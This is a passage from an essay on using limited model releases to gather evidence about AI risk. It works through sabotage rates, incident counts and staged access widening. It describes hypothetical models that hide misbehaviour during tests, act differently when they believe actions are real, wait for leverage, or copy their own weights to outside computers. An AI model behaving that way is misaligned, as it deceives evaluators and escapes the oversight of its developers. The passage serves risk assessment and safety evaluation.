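A developer that doesn't like any of these estimates can try to replace them with observations by first giving the model to a small number of users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks, and they ran into new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

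OpenAI survived these failures and could learn from them. They also show how failure rates from earlier models can mislead. OpenAI points out that a model that works for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. If an ordinary run has 20 actions, a long one has 2,000, and each action carries the same tiny risk, the long run is about 100 times as risky.

Not every assessment can use evidence of this kind. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) left out most of what it had learned after deployment, so that it could apply the same analysis to later models before their release. A developer can use a limited release to get some of the evidence that METR had about Opus 4.6 before deciding whether to release a model more widely.

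Suppose Model N's developer begins with 10 million runs by selected customers, 1% of the billion it plans for the year. If a dangerous model that couldn't hide its behaviour would make a noticeable attempt at sabotage about once in a million real runs, it would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of making none in 10 million. Seeing no attempts would therefore practically rule out that kind of model. But most of the 0.42% credence came from models that can hide their behaviour, so it would fall only to 0.38%. If half of those models would stop hiding once they believed their actions were real, the credence would fall to 0.19%. Real use can provide evidence that tests can't, but only about models that behave differently in real use than in tests.

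The developer also has to notice the failures and know what to divide them by. The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed amount to one in 47,000 transcripts in its first scan and one in 120 million in its wider search. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many more transcripts from other kinds of work. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. They are therefore closer to one failure observed four times than to four independent failures, and neither rate is much help in predicting what would happen under a different error.

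Limited release fails for a harm that can't be undone. If the risk is spread evenly over Model N's runs, the first 1% of runs carries about 1% of the year's risk, which the information gained may justify. But a model that wanted to copy its weights to outside computers might do so at the first good opportunity, and the limited release would then carry nearly all the risk. Anthropic's August report treats irreversible threats from internal use separately and argues that safeguards would probably stop them too. thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent a future model from copying itself to outside computers or limit the damage afterwards. Anthropic had acknowledged in the pilot report that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions, since people get only one chance to catch a model that acts only once.

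The record from a limited release can also stop applying as use grows. Selected customers are less likely than the general public to include someone who wants a weapon, so 10 million harmless conversations with them are weak evidence about misuse. The model's behavior may also change. thezvi suggests that a model might misbehave only when it has the leverage to gain a lot. A model might gain that leverage as it goes from doing small tasks for a hundred companies to running much of the software at thousands.

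The developer can reduce this problem by widening access in steps and checking at each one whether the users, tasks and permissions still resemble those in the record. If it goes from 10 million runs to 100 million with similar customers, the old record is still a reasonable guide to the common failures. But if it also lets the model act without human approval, it has changed the set-up and has to start counting again.
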